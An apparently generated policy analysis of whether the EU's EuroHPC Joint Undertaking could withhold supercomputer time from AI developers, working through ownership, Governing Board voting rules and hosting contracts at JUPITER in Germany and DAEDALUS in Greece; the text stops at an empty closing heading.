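# EuroHPC AI Factories and AI Gigafactories as computing power the EU could withhold

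## What EuroHPC owns, what it buys and what withholding would mean

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and computing time with EU and national money. Scientists use its machines for work such as climate modelling and drug design. Since 2024 EuroHPC has also been building a network of AI Factories, publicly funded centres that offer AI developers a supercomputer, or part of one, along with data and expert support. The next step is the AI Gigafactory, a planned facility that a consortium builds and runs, with at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the largest AI Factory. EuroHPC launched the call for gigafactories on 30 July 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

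EU institutions present the AI Factories and Gigafactories as research and industrial policy. They also interest people who want governments to be able to slow or halt dangerous AI development, because a public body that owns the processors might be able to refuse a developer access to them. To block a developer from using a private data centre, it would need a law, an order and someone to enforce it. How much of an advantage public ownership gives depends on what the Joint Undertaking owns, what it only buys, and whose help it needs to refuse access.

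### Computing power as a point of control

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a body of data, on thousands of processors at once, often for weeks. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes why regulators target computing power before data or code: training runs use so much electricity that others can detect them, governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what the finished model can do.

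Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, and that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. The finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few chips, and its files are easy to copy. Withholding computing power therefore has the most effect before or during training.

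Several proposals build on this. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine chips with a built-in ceiling on operations, a registry of who holds which chips, and export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting government oversight. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes furthest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. (One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 processor. Sixteen H100s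 cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Much of what these plans require does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure their own usage would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. Publicly owned machines are attractive because their owner can turn customers away without special chips.

The main doubt is that a refusal stops working once the developer needs less computing power or finds it elsewhere. Barnett reports estimates that the computing power required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 25,000 processors today would therefore take about 2,800 in two years at the low end of that range, and about seven at the high end. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can reach frontier capabilities without extra training by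 letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Barnett's partial reply is that very heavy use of this kind may need a large cluster, which a government could still see.

Relocation is a more immediate problem than falling costs for a body that controls only some of the machines. Falling costs weaken a control over years, but a refused developer can start looking for another supplier the same day. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others or take it to another country. Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country to be effective, and guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The value of a European refusal therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity there is outside the Joint Undertaking's reach.

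### A research body with three mandates

The EU created the Joint Undertaking in 2018. Its present charter, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), rests on Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up joint bodies to carry out its research programmes. That legal basis limits what the Joint Undertaking may do. Under its statutes, each of its organs may pursue only the regulation's objectives, which are to develop and deploy supercomputers and to widen their use. These objectives do not include restraining AI, so a refusal on safety grounds would have to rely on rules that the Council wrote for allocating computing time, such as the conditions of access or the references to the Union's security.

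The members of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking are the EU, represented by the Commission, the Participating States and two industry associations. Participating States are member countries that need not belong to the EU; Norway and Iceland were among them from the start. The EuroHPC JU website now lists 38 Participating States, so at least eleven are outside the EU. Countries outside the EU can hold computing time, but the supercomputers must be located in an EU country. The Governing Board makes the decisions, with half of the votes held by the Commission and half by the Participating States. The industry associations have no seat on the board.

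The Council has defined the Joint Undertaking's tasks in three steps. The 2021 regulation covers supercomputers and quantum computers. An amendment of June 2024, Regulation 2024/1732, added the AI Factories. According to EuroHPC JU (2024), it took effect on 9 July 2024 and allowed the Joint Undertaking to buy machines designed for AI and to upgrade older ones, chiefly so that start-ups and other European users could train models. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) then added the gigafactories. Under it, the Joint Undertaking is to "develop and operate" the AI Factories, but only to support the establishment of gigafactories and access to them. When this amendment took effect in January, the European Commission said in *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) that it planned the gigafactory call for the first quarter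 of the year, but the call came four months after that quarter ended.

EuroHPC's budget grew along with its tasks. The 2021 text allowed an EU contribution of up to €3.08 billion, and in 2026 the Council of the EU raised the ceiling to €4.12 billion. The Participating States must at least match the EU contribution. Twice the new ceiling is €8.24 billion, in line with the total budget of €8.2 billion on the Joint Undertaking's website.

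The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is also temporary and legally expires on 31 December 2033. The public stake in a gigafactory, whether equipment or purchased computing time, lasts at least five years from the agreed start. Unless the Council extends the Joint Undertaking's term, the stake in a site that opens after 2028 would outlast it.

There are now 19 AI Factories, including six that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking added in October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Thirteen smaller "antennas" link other countries to the network. The Joint Undertaking counts only 14 supercomputers, fewer than the number of factories. The eight that have been in service longest are three that ranked among the world's ten fastest in mid-2024 (LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain) and five smaller systems (Vega in Slovenia, Karolina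 in Czechia, MeluXina in Luxembourg, Discoverer in Bulgaria and Deucalion in Portugal). JUPITER in Germany, DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, which together hold 27,104 NVIDIA processors, were still coming into full service in January 2026.

The machines that the public owns are large enough to cross the thresholds in law and in treaty drafts, but too small to train the largest models. The largest AI Factories should end up with around 25,000 advanced processors each. If each processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an H100, the whole machine performs roughly 10¹⁹ a second. It would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty draft of Scher and colleagues, in 28 hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, would take just under twelve days, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP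 would take more than three years. The Council of the EU accordingly expects the most advanced AI Factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models" and leaves the next generation of frontier models to the gigafactories.

### Owner, operator, holder of time and user

Several parties can have rights over one supercomputer. Suppose the Joint Undertaking owns a machine with 10,000 processors, and a university computing centre houses it and runs it day to day. The centre is the hosting entity, and its contract with the Joint Undertaking is the hosting agreement. The EU has paid half of the cost, so it holds half of the machine's access time, which is the computing time available to users. This half is called the Union's share, and the host country holds the other half. If a start-up applies to the Joint Undertaking and receives 500 processors for 90 days, it is a user, with a claim to that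 computing time but no ownership of the machine.

The machine provides 87.6 million processor-hours a year, of which the Union's share is 43.8 million. The start-up's grant is 1.08 million, just over one per cent of the total. At the speed assumed above, that is still enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the ceiling in the treaty draft. If the Joint Undertaking took the grant back, the host country could replace it from its own half of the machine's hours, which is about forty times the size of the grant.

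The arrangements vary with the kind of machine. The Council of the EU set out three in 2021 and a fourth in 2026, not counting quantum computers.

| Kind of machine | Owner | Operator | EU's part of the access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | Joint Undertaking | Hosting entity | Up to 50% |
| Mid-range supercomputer | Joint Undertaking together with the host country or a group of countries | Hosting entity | Up to 35% |
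| Industrial-grade supercomputer | Joint Undertaking, alone or with private partners | Hosting entity | Up to 35% |
| AI Gigafactory | Consortium; the Joint Undertaking owns a part only if the EU pays for equipment | Hosting entity that the consortium names | In proportion to what the EU pays |

The EU pays up to half of the cost of buying and running the AI Factories' supercomputers, according to the Council of the EU.

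Even when the Joint Undertaking is the sole owner of a supercomputer, the 2021 regulation requires it to entrust the machine's operation to a hosting entity. The staff who can suspend an account or cut the power therefore do not work for the Joint Undertaking.

Gigafactories are further from the original idea of public ownership. The 2026 regulation lets the EU either pay for part of the equipment and own that part, or buy a guaranteed amount of access time. The 2026 tender uses the access-time option. The public side is then like a customer with a long contract, sharing the building with other customers. These may include an anchor customer, which is a large buyer, such as a cloud company, that commits early to much of the capacity. The public side also has influence through a public governance body, where the Commission and the countries that fund the site have seats. The gigafactory needs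 this body's prior approval for certain foreign users and for changes of control or purpose.

### Four ways to withhold computing time

Withholding can mean refusing new access time, ending access already granted, giving the time to someone else, or switching the machine off. Each requires a different party's cooperation.

Refusing new computing time requires the least cooperation from others. The Governing Board sets the rules for the Union's share, and the Joint Undertaking can turn down the start-up's next application without the computing centre's help. However, the Council of the EU made fair and transparent peer review the guiding principle for free access, so a refusal for reasons of AI safety would need a basis in the published conditions, and changing those takes a Board decision. The host country allots its own half of the time, so the start-up could still apply there unless the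 host country also refused.

Once a grant is in use, the Joint Undertaking needs the computing centre's cooperation to end it early. The start-up's programs run on accounts that the centre controls, and the hosting agreement obliges the centre to give users access and a stated quality of service. The Joint Undertaking would have to find a term in the user's conditions that permits early termination and then get the centre to act, which the centre could do within minutes. If the centre refused, the Joint Undertaking would have to go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which hears disputes under every hosting agreement, and a full case there would be very unlikely to end within the start-up's 90 days.

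The Commission's clearest right is to have computing time given to someone else. At the Union's request, the Executive Director, who heads the Joint Undertaking's staff, must grant direct access to projects that the Union considers essential in an emergency or for its security and defence. The request needs no vote, although the Board sets the terms for such access in advance. The 2026 wording also drops the earlier statement that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, which makes a military or security request easier to reconcile with the rest of the text. However, this is an indirect way to stop a training run, because the Commission needs a real project with work to run, and the start-up loses its place only if that project fills the processors the start-up was using.

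This emergency right may not cover the gigafactories. It applies to a "EuroHPC supercomputer", which the 2021 regulation defines as a system that the Joint Undertaking owns in full or in part. A gigafactory where the public side only buys computing time falls outside that definition. The Board can still write special rules for security projects, but only for the time that the EU has bought.

Switching the machine off is physically the simplest option, since the operator can do it immediately, but it is legally the hardest for the owner. The Joint Undertaking can transfer, sell or decommission a high-end machine only by decision of the Governing Board, and no earlier than five years after the machine has passed its acceptance test. The ownership articles of the 2021 regulation give it no power to order a temporary shutdown, so a quick one would depend on the hosting agreement or the operator's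 goodwill. A shutdown would also take away the host country's half and stop every medical or climate project on the machine, just to cut off a single user with 500 processors. At a gigafactory, the consortium and its hosting entity control the power supply, so the public buyers would have to ask them to shut out paying customers.

What Brussels could stop at a particular site therefore depends on who owns the machine, who operates it, who must agree to a stop, how fast the stop could take effect, and where the developer could take the work instead. Speed matters because a mid-sized training run may last only days or weeks.

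## JUPITER in Germany, a supercomputer the Joint Undertaking owns outright

If ownership gives Brussels a way to stop AI training anywhere, it is most likely to do so at JUPITER, because the machine is Europe's most powerful supercomputer, AI companies can use it, and the Joint Undertaking owns all of it. JUPITER is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre in western Germany.

### The machine and who paid for it

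German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025. It was the first European computer to reach one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ calculations a second. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), its main section holds about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a general-purpose processor with an AI processor of the H100's generation. The same announcement gives a speed of 80 exaflops for AI work, but that assumes low-precision arithmetic and data in which many values are zero. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, a training run would reach about an eighth of that speed. JUPITER ranked fourth in the world when it opened and is still among the five fastest, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

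The Joint Undertaking bought JUPITER from two European companies, Eviden and ParTec. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) puts the expected budget for purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance at €273 million. The European Commission gave a maximum cost of €500 million, which presumably also includes running costs. Under both figures, the Joint Undertaking pays half, the German federal research ministry a quarter, and the science ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia the last quarter. These shares determine who receives computing time and who can vote on the machine's future.

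The Joint Undertaking paid half the cost of JUPITER and is its sole owner. Under Article 11 of the regulation that the Council of the EU adopted in 2021, Germany gets computing time for its half but no share of ownership. The hosting entity that Article 9 requires is the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of Forschungszentrum Jülich. This research centre is a company owned by the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia, which together paid Germany's half. The people who can close a user's account at JUPITER therefore work for a company that those two governments own.

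JUPITER is also the core of an AI Factory, which the Joint Undertaking selected in March 2025. *Europe’s AI Booster*, from the Jülich Aachen Research Alliance (JARA), puts the factory's funding at about €55 million, from EuroHPC, the federal ministry and the science ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse. The money supports work in fields such as healthcare, energy and education. The factory also has a separate module, JARVIS, which lets people use finished AI models over the cloud. Cutting off training on JUPITER's main section would not by itself stop people from using models on JARVIS.

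### Two routes to the same processors

The EU provides half of JUPITER's funding and gets half of its access time in return. The Joint Undertaking allots that half through its own calls for applications. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, allots the other half through German calls. Both bodies assess applications by peer review.

The Joint Undertaking and Germany split JUPITER's processor-hours rather than its processors. With 24,000 processors, JUPITER provides about 210 million processor-hours a year, so each side has about 105 million to allocate. A project with German hours can still run on most of the machine at once if the operator schedules it that way. If the Joint Undertaking stopped every AI project using its half of the hours, Germany could in theory still use the whole machine to train AI models for six months of the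 year.

Companies have already found that the two routes differ. TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026), which summarizes a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, describes a delay of several months after the inauguration before companies had access. Nobody had authorised private use, the funders disagreed about who should pay for large training runs, and the operator was still working on a price list. While German start-ups were held up in the national procedure, Tilde, a language-technology company, got access by applying through the EU's calls.

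This episode is the best available evidence on withholding at JUPITER, although no one intended it as a safety measure. It confirms that refusing new access is easy. The funders kept a class of users off Europe's fastest computer for months, without an order or a vote, by not finishing the paperwork. Tilde's case also shows how a developer can get round a refusal by only one side.

The cap on commercial use does little to limit dangerous training. The Council of the EU limits paid commercial use to 20% of the Union's share of each machine. At JUPITER, that is 10% of the machine's total capacity, or about 21 million processor-hours a year. (TechCentral.ie describes a limit of 20% of the whole machine's annual capacity and traces it to EU rules on state aid.) The cap restricts hours regardless of what a company does with them, and 21 million hours are enough to use the entire machine for more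 than five weeks. Smaller companies can also get free time for their own innovation projects, outside the commercial service that the cap covers.

### Who can outvote Germany

The Governing Board uses different voting rules for different decisions, and Germany's voting power ranges from almost none to a veto. The Commission must cast its half of the votes as a single block, and no decision passes without them.

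Changing the access conditions for the Union's share is the easiest decision for the Commission to win. Each Participating State has an equal vote, and a proposal passes if the Commission and at least 19 of the 38 states vote for it. Germany alone could not block new conditions on a machine in its own territory. Twenty states could block them by voting no or staying away, because absent members count in the total. The eleven or more members outside the EU could supply more than half of a blocking group. These rules date from 2021. The amendment that took effect on 20 January 2026 added separate voting rules for gigafactories but did not change those for supercomputers.

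Selling JUPITER, transferring it to Jülich or decommissioning it requires at least 75% of all votes, and here money determines the states' weight. The Council of the EU divides the national half of the votes among the Participating States in proportion to what each has contributed to the particular machine. For JUPITER, the two German ministries supply the entire national contribution. The arithmetic is then short:

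| Voter | Share of JUPITER's cost | Share of votes on selling or decommissioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, for the EU | 50% | 50% |
| Germany (federal and state ministries together) | 50% | 50% |
| The other 37 Participating States | 0% | 0% |

The Commission alone is 25 points short of the threshold, so either it or Germany can block the decision. Germany would keep its veto even if other countries bought into the machine later, as long as they supplied less than half of the national contribution. North Rhine-Westphalia has no vote because each country sends one representative, but the federal government would find it awkward to vote away a machine the state helped buy.

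The timing makes this decision useless in an emergency anyway. If JUPITER passed its acceptance test around the time of its inauguration, the five-year minimum for high-end machines runs until the second half of 2030. By then its processors would be far behind the newest ones, since data centres are already installing the next generation. The Board has to transfer, sell or decommission any machines the Joint Undertaking still owns when it expires at the end of 2033.

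A safety regulator would most likely want a temporary halt, a measure between changing the access conditions and scrapping the machine. The regulation does not assign the task of ordering one to anyone. Under the Statutes, tasks that belong to no particular body fall to the Board, and the Statutes list this power among the general tasks that the Board decides by equal votes. On that reading, the Commission and 19 states could order a temporary halt to JUPITER over Germany's objection.

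Germany would have two good replies. The regulation gives the host country all the access time that the EU has not paid for, and nothing in it lets the Board take that time back. A long enough halt would also amount to decommissioning, which Germany can veto. The Commission would have a stronger case if it asked the Board to pause only the Union's share, but that would leave the German half running.

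The Commission can suspend the EU's payments to the Joint Undertaking, but only if the Joint Undertaking fails to meet the conditions for the funding, if other members do not pay their share, or in response to a formal evaluation. A disagreement about one training run meets none of these conditions. Suspending payments would also disrupt every other machine the EU supports long before it stopped JUPITER, whose other funders could pay the electricity bill.

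### Whether a safety halt fits the purpose

Even with enough votes, the Board could act only within the regulation's objectives, as Article 4(2) of the Statutes requires. It is debatable whether a halt on safety grounds falls within those objectives, and no court has ruled on the question.

The first argument against is that the verbs in those objectives are about building computing infrastructure and getting more people to use it. In the version that the Council of the EU adopted in January 2026, the purpose of the AI Factories is to build a "dynamic, innovative, sustainable and resilient AI ecosystem". Switching off AI training would be close to the opposite. The text mentions safeguarding the Union's interests, but in connection with buying supercomputers and supporting the spread of the technology. The 2026 amendment also requires contracts for gigafactories to give the EU powers of scrutiny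 and control to protect its security. The Council wrote no such requirement for supercomputers, and a court could infer that it did not intend one.

The case in favour rests mainly on the Board's power over access. The regulation lets the Board set specific conditions for different types of users or applications, and does not list the grounds for doing so. The Board also has some experience of deciding what a machine is for, having published a decision in mid-2025 to repurpose LEVENTE, a planned mid-range supercomputer in Hungary, for AI (listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*). The Joint Undertaking's mission calls for infrastructure that is secure as well as widely used. The title of the 2024 amendment that created the AI Factories, cited in full by EuroHPC JU, refers to European leadership in "trustworthy artificial intelligence". The recitals to the 2026 amendment begin with the EU's AI Act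 and go on to mention responsible innovation and guardrails. On this view, keeping an unsafe project off the machine is part of operating an AI Factory properly, in the same way that a laboratory can refuse an unsafe experiment without giving up on research.

Titles and recitals help a court interpret an unclear article, but they cannot create a power that the articles leave out. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how the Board designed the measure. Requiring training runs above a certain size to pass a safety assessment first would probably survive a legal challenge. The requirement would leave the machine in use, apply to a type of application, and treat everyone in that category alike, as the regulation requires for security and quality of service. Refusing a run because it broke the AI Act would be safer still, since the Board would be applying existing law rather than pursuing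 a new aim of its own.

A ban on all AI training at JUPITER would be much harder to defend, because it would contradict the Joint Undertaking's duty to operate the AI Factories. A rule aimed at one named developer would be hard to reconcile with equal treatment. Anyone the Joint Undertaking refused could ask the EU courts to annul the refusal, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise a decision but not overturn it.

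The purpose limit is thus less of an obstacle to conditions the Board sets in advance than to a sudden stop. A government that wanted the option of withholding JUPITER's computing power would have to get the conditions for doing so into the access rules before any problem arose, and get 19 countries to agree to them when most of those countries want more AI computing.

### Acting before the Board meets

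The Executive Director manages the Joint Undertaking from day to day but can stop very little alone. The Statutes make the Director responsible for signing contracts, monitoring how hosting entities run the machines and checking how the Union's share is allotted. The Director can also give computing time to an emergency project, but this can stop a training run only indirectly. A clause allowing "any other measures" covers only measures for assessing the Joint Undertaking's progress.

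The Commission cannot fill this gap by giving the Director orders. The Director is accountable to the Board and acts "with complete independence" within the powers of the post. The Commission proposes candidates and can propose a dismissal, but the Board appoints and dismisses the Director.

However, the Board may delegate further tasks to the Director. It could decide once, under the equal-vote rule, to let the Director suspend a project on the Union's share whenever certain conditions are met, such as a formal finding that a model is dangerous. The Director could then suspend a project by signing a decision in Luxembourg and calling Jülich. This looks like the easiest way for the Joint Undertaking to use its ownership of JUPITER at short notice. The delegation would still have to fit within the purpose limit, and the user's terms would have to allow the suspension.

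Without such a delegation, someone has to request a special meeting of the Board. The Commission, the chair or a majority of the Participating States' representatives can do so. The Director can request one only when a member has failed to pay its contribution, so a Director who learned of a dangerous training run would have to persuade one of the others to request a meeting. The chair then convenes it, and the Commission's representative, who is always vice-chair, can replace the chair where necessary.

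The Statutes set no minimum notice period for these meetings and leave such details to the Board's rules of procedure, which the Board amended in 2025. For comparison, the rules of procedure of the EU's cybersecurity competence centre (ECCC, 2022) require the chair to send the invitation, agenda and papers at least 14 days before a meeting. If EuroHPC's notice period were similar, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using all of JUPITER could start on the day the invitations went out and finish about two days before the Board met.

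If the notice period were short, the Commission would need 19 countries to take part and agree within days, because absentees count in the total. Many of the countries' representatives usually deal with research funding and might want to consult their governments first.

The Board could hold back a new project without a special meeting, because it approves the list of successful proposals in each round of its regular access call, as a decision published in August 2025 shows. If a project worried the Commission, the Board could act at that stage, provided the published criteria gave it a reason.

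### The shutdowns of May 2020

The computing centres can act much faster than any of these bodies. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, and the centres locked their users out.

On Monday 11 May the University of Edinburgh disabled access to ARCHER, then the United Kingdom's national research supercomputer. The same day, the organisation that coordinates university supercomputing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced the closure of five systems, including Hawk in Stuttgart. On Thursday 14 May the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich disconnected a cluster from the internet. Later that day Jülich closed the supercomputers JUWELS and JURECA, along with the server that gave users access to their data. ARCHER stayed closed for more than a week while its operators replaced every user's password and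 access key.

The operators made these decisions themselves, without waiting for their funders to meet. The Joint Undertaking had no part in them because it did not yet have a supercomputer in service. Jülich's closure is the most useful precedent because the same centre now runs JUPITER. The closure makes it very likely that Jülich could shut out one JUPITER user, or all of them, on the day it decided to.

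Locking users out does not always stop their work, however. Edinburgh told ARCHER's users they could no longer log in or submit new jobs, but jobs already running or waiting in the queue would continue. A training run can go on for days without anyone logging in. To halt one, the operator has to cancel the job, which is as quick as locking users out but is a separate decision.

The events of 2020 also came five years before JUPITER opened. The centres were protecting their own systems from intruders, and hardly anyone would have disputed their right to do so. A request from Brussels to cancel a legitimate customer's training run would put Jülich in a different position. The regulation protects the Joint Undertaking from liability for damage that a hosting entity causes in operating a machine, so if Jülich acted on an informal request and the customer sued, the centre might have to pay. Its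 lawyers would have good reason to ask first for a written instruction and the Board decision or contract term that authorised it.

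## DAEDALUS in Greece, a supercomputer owned jointly with member countries

The Joint Undertaking is the sole owner of JUPITER. DAEDALUS, at Lavrion near Athens, is a mid-range supercomputer, so the Joint Undertaking shares ownership of it with the host countries and gets at most 35% of its access time. A draft contract for DAEDALUS shows what a part-owner can demand of the operator.

### The machine and its owners

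The Joint Undertaking and GRNET, Greece's national body for research computing, inaugurated DAEDALUS on 19 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The machine stands in a former power station and ranked 31st in the world in June. *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GRNET planned to admit users gradually from December, so computing time is only now being allocated. DAEDALUS will also be the main computer of PHAROS, the Greek AI Factory, according to GRNET's *DAEDALUS Among the World’s Leading Supercomputers*.

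DAEDALUS has just over 2,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. JUPITER uses the same type and has twelve times as many. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole DAEDALUS machine about two weeks, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly five months.

The Union's share depends on how much the EU pays, and the published figures suggest that the share is at or very near the 35% cap. Protothema's *Greek supercomputer “Daedalus”* puts EuroHPC's contribution at up to €12.68 million and Greece's at €29.2 million. EuroHPC's contribution is 35% of €36.2 million. Greece's is the remaining 65% plus 24% Greek value-added tax, which the host country must pay.

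Part of the Greek money came from the EU's own recovery fund. However, under the rule the Council of the EU adopted in 2021, only money from the Joint Undertaking's own budget counts towards the Union's share. The EU therefore helped pay for computing time that Greece controls.

Greece divides its 65% with Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro, the other members of the hosting consortium. GRNET (2022) planned for these partners to contribute staff instead of money: one full-time post from Cyprus, one and a half from North Macedonia and half a post from Montenegro. In return, each receives access time for its own users. A developer whom the Joint Undertaking turned away might therefore be able to ask up to four governments, two of them outside the EU.

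### What GRNET has to carry out

The Joint Undertaking and GRNET signed their hosting agreement in November 2022, according to EuroHPC JU's *The way is open to building a EuroHPC world-class supercomputer in Greece* (2022). The signed text does not appear to be public, but an unsigned template is available. This template, EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), leaves the host's name blank in some places and still names GRNET and the four countries in others. The signed contract may have different deadlines and sums, but the regulation prescribes most of the subjects it must cover.

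Under the template, the Governing Board decides who may use the Union's share, and GRNET must carry out its decisions. The Joint Undertaking must tell GRNET of any change to access rights at least 15 working days before the period of use begins. An access right can belong to a single user or to a group, so the same procedure should work for removing one project or every project from the Union's share. Greece sets its own procedure for the remaining computing time, and the consortium only has to tell the Joint Undertaking how its members have divided it.

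GRNET, the operator, could close an account on the day the Joint Undertaking asked, but the notice period protects it from being accused of a breach by the Joint Undertaking if it takes the full 15 days.

The Joint Undertaking would also have a fair chance of finding out whether GRNET had complied. GRNET has to report how many jobs each user submitted every month and keep access records online for at least 90 days. The Joint Undertaking can audit the use of the machine and inspect the site at seven days' notice. These checks would probably reveal whether a developer that had been refused access was back on the machine using Greece's share of computing time, though the Joint Undertaking would have no right to remove that developer.

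### Withdrawing the whole Union share

If the Board voted on Monday 1 February 2027 to end all use of the Union's share, and the Joint Undertaking notified GRNET the same day, GRNET would have to apply the decision on Monday 22 February at the earliest, fifteen working days later. The date could be much later, because the template does not define the period of use. If GRNET and the Joint Undertaking worked in half-year periods starting in January, the change would take effect on 1 July.

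The EU's share of computing time on DAEDALUS, with 2,000 chips, is about 6.1 million processor-hours a year. On 22 February, all projects holding part of that share would have to stop, except any the Board exempted.

The other 11.4 million processor-hours would be unaffected. That is enough for sixteen training runs a year of 10²⁴ FLOP each. A developer that obtained some of this time could restart from its last saved copy of the model, which would already be on the machine's disks. The only delay would be waiting for one of the four countries to approve the project.

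Some runs would finish before the withdrawal took effect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 700,000 processor-hours, or 11% of the Union's yearly share. If GRNET gave such a run the whole machine from 1 February, it would finish by the 15th, a week before the deadline. On half the machine, the run would take 29 days and would be almost three quarters complete when the withdrawal took effect.

If the Union's share sat idle, use could not rise above 65%. The template sets a target of more than 75% in every month, and GRNET and the Joint Undertaking are jointly responsible for meeting it. GRNET could not take over the idle time on its own, because it has to keep the EU's percentage available to the Joint Undertaking. But if the two agreed to let national projects use it, developers on the Greek side would have more computing power than before the withdrawal.

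Under the amendment that the Council of the EU adopted in January 2026, Greece could also lend the Joint Undertaking uncommitted computing time on its AI Factory, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. This would bring more of DAEDALUS under the Joint Undertaking's control, but lending is voluntary.

### Whether a part-owner can stop the whole machine

To withhold the remaining 65%, the Joint Undertaking would have to claim a right to halt DAEDALUS. Its best argument is that GRNET operates the machine "on behalf of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking", which suggests that GRNET should follow the Joint Undertaking's instructions. The template also frees GRNET from liability for incidents or damage resulting from those instructions, and excludes downtime caused by the Joint Undertaking from GRNET's availability figures.

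Greece would answer that these clauses only settle who bears the cost when an instruction causes trouble. Neither they nor any other clause in the template gives the Joint Undertaking the power to order a shutdown. The contract also entitles the consortium to its share of the access time, and Greece is a co-owner that put in nearly twice as much money as the Joint Undertaking. Greece's argument is the stronger one, because a contract this detailed about notice periods and monthly reports would probably state so large a power explicitly.

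### If GRNET refused

GRNET might also leave EU-approved accounts open after 22 February, perhaps because the Greek government objected to the Board's decision. Under the template, both sides must first seek a friendly settlement, and then the Joint Undertaking can take a series of formal steps. The dates below assume that each notice arrives the day it is sent and that GRNET never replies.

| Date in 2027 | What the Joint Undertaking could do |
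|---|---|
| 22 February | Send a formal notice, which GRNET has ten days to answer |
| 4 March | Send a reminder, with another ten days to answer |
| 14 March | Announce cuts in payments, with ten days for comments, and damages, with thirty |
| 24 March | Cut payments or recover money already paid |
| 13 April | Impose the damages |
| 23 April | Terminate the contract for a serious breach, if it gave notice of the breach on 22 February |

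None of these steps closes an account. They only make refusal more expensive, and the price is low. The template sets damages for delay at

0.20 × *CH* × *h*

where *CH* is the cost of a "computational hour" and *h* is the length of the breach in hours. A separate grant agreement defines *CH*. The purchase price of DAEDALUS spread over five years comes to about €830 an hour, so €1,000 is a reasonable guess for the whole machine with running costs. A refusal lasting from 22 February to 13 April, or 1,200 hours, would then cost GRNET €240,000. If *CH* instead means an hour on a single processor, the bill would be €120. In either case the total cannot exceed €1 million in a calendar year.

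The Joint Undertaking could also sue for its actual losses. GRNET's liability is normally limited to the remaining value of the machine, but the limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and a deliberate refusal would probably count as that. A loss would be hard to prove, however, because the Joint Undertaking had decided to leave the time unused and would lose little money if someone else went on using it.

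GRNET's most likely defence would be force majeure, the rule that excuses a party when an exceptional event outside its control prevents it from meeting its obligations. The template gives war, terrorist attacks and natural disasters as examples, and rules out most strikes and financial difficulties. If the Greek government ordered GRNET to keep a project running, GRNET could say that the order was beyond its control. The Joint Undertaking would reply that Greece belongs to the consortium GRNET represents and should not be able to create its own excuse. The Joint Undertaking could not use the clause to stop a dangerous run, because the clause excuses failures to act and does not empower anyone to give orders.

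In the dispute, only a court order could oblige GRNET to close the accounts. EU law governs the contract, and Greek law fills any gaps. Disputes go to the General Court in Luxembourg, with an appeal to the Court of Justice. Cases at the General Court have recently taken about a year and a half on average. If the Joint Undertaking sued in late March 2027, it could expect a judgment around September 2028, long after any training run on DAEDALUS had finished.

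The Joint Undertaking could ask for an interim order in the meantime. The court's president can grant one within weeks, or within days in an extreme case, if the applicant shows that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Judges rarely accept that a loss of money is irreparable, so the Joint Undertaking would have to rely on the danger of the training run. It would then have to persuade the president that preventing such dangers is part of the Joint Undertaking's job, and the regulation does not make clear whether it is.

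### Termination and the end of co-ownership

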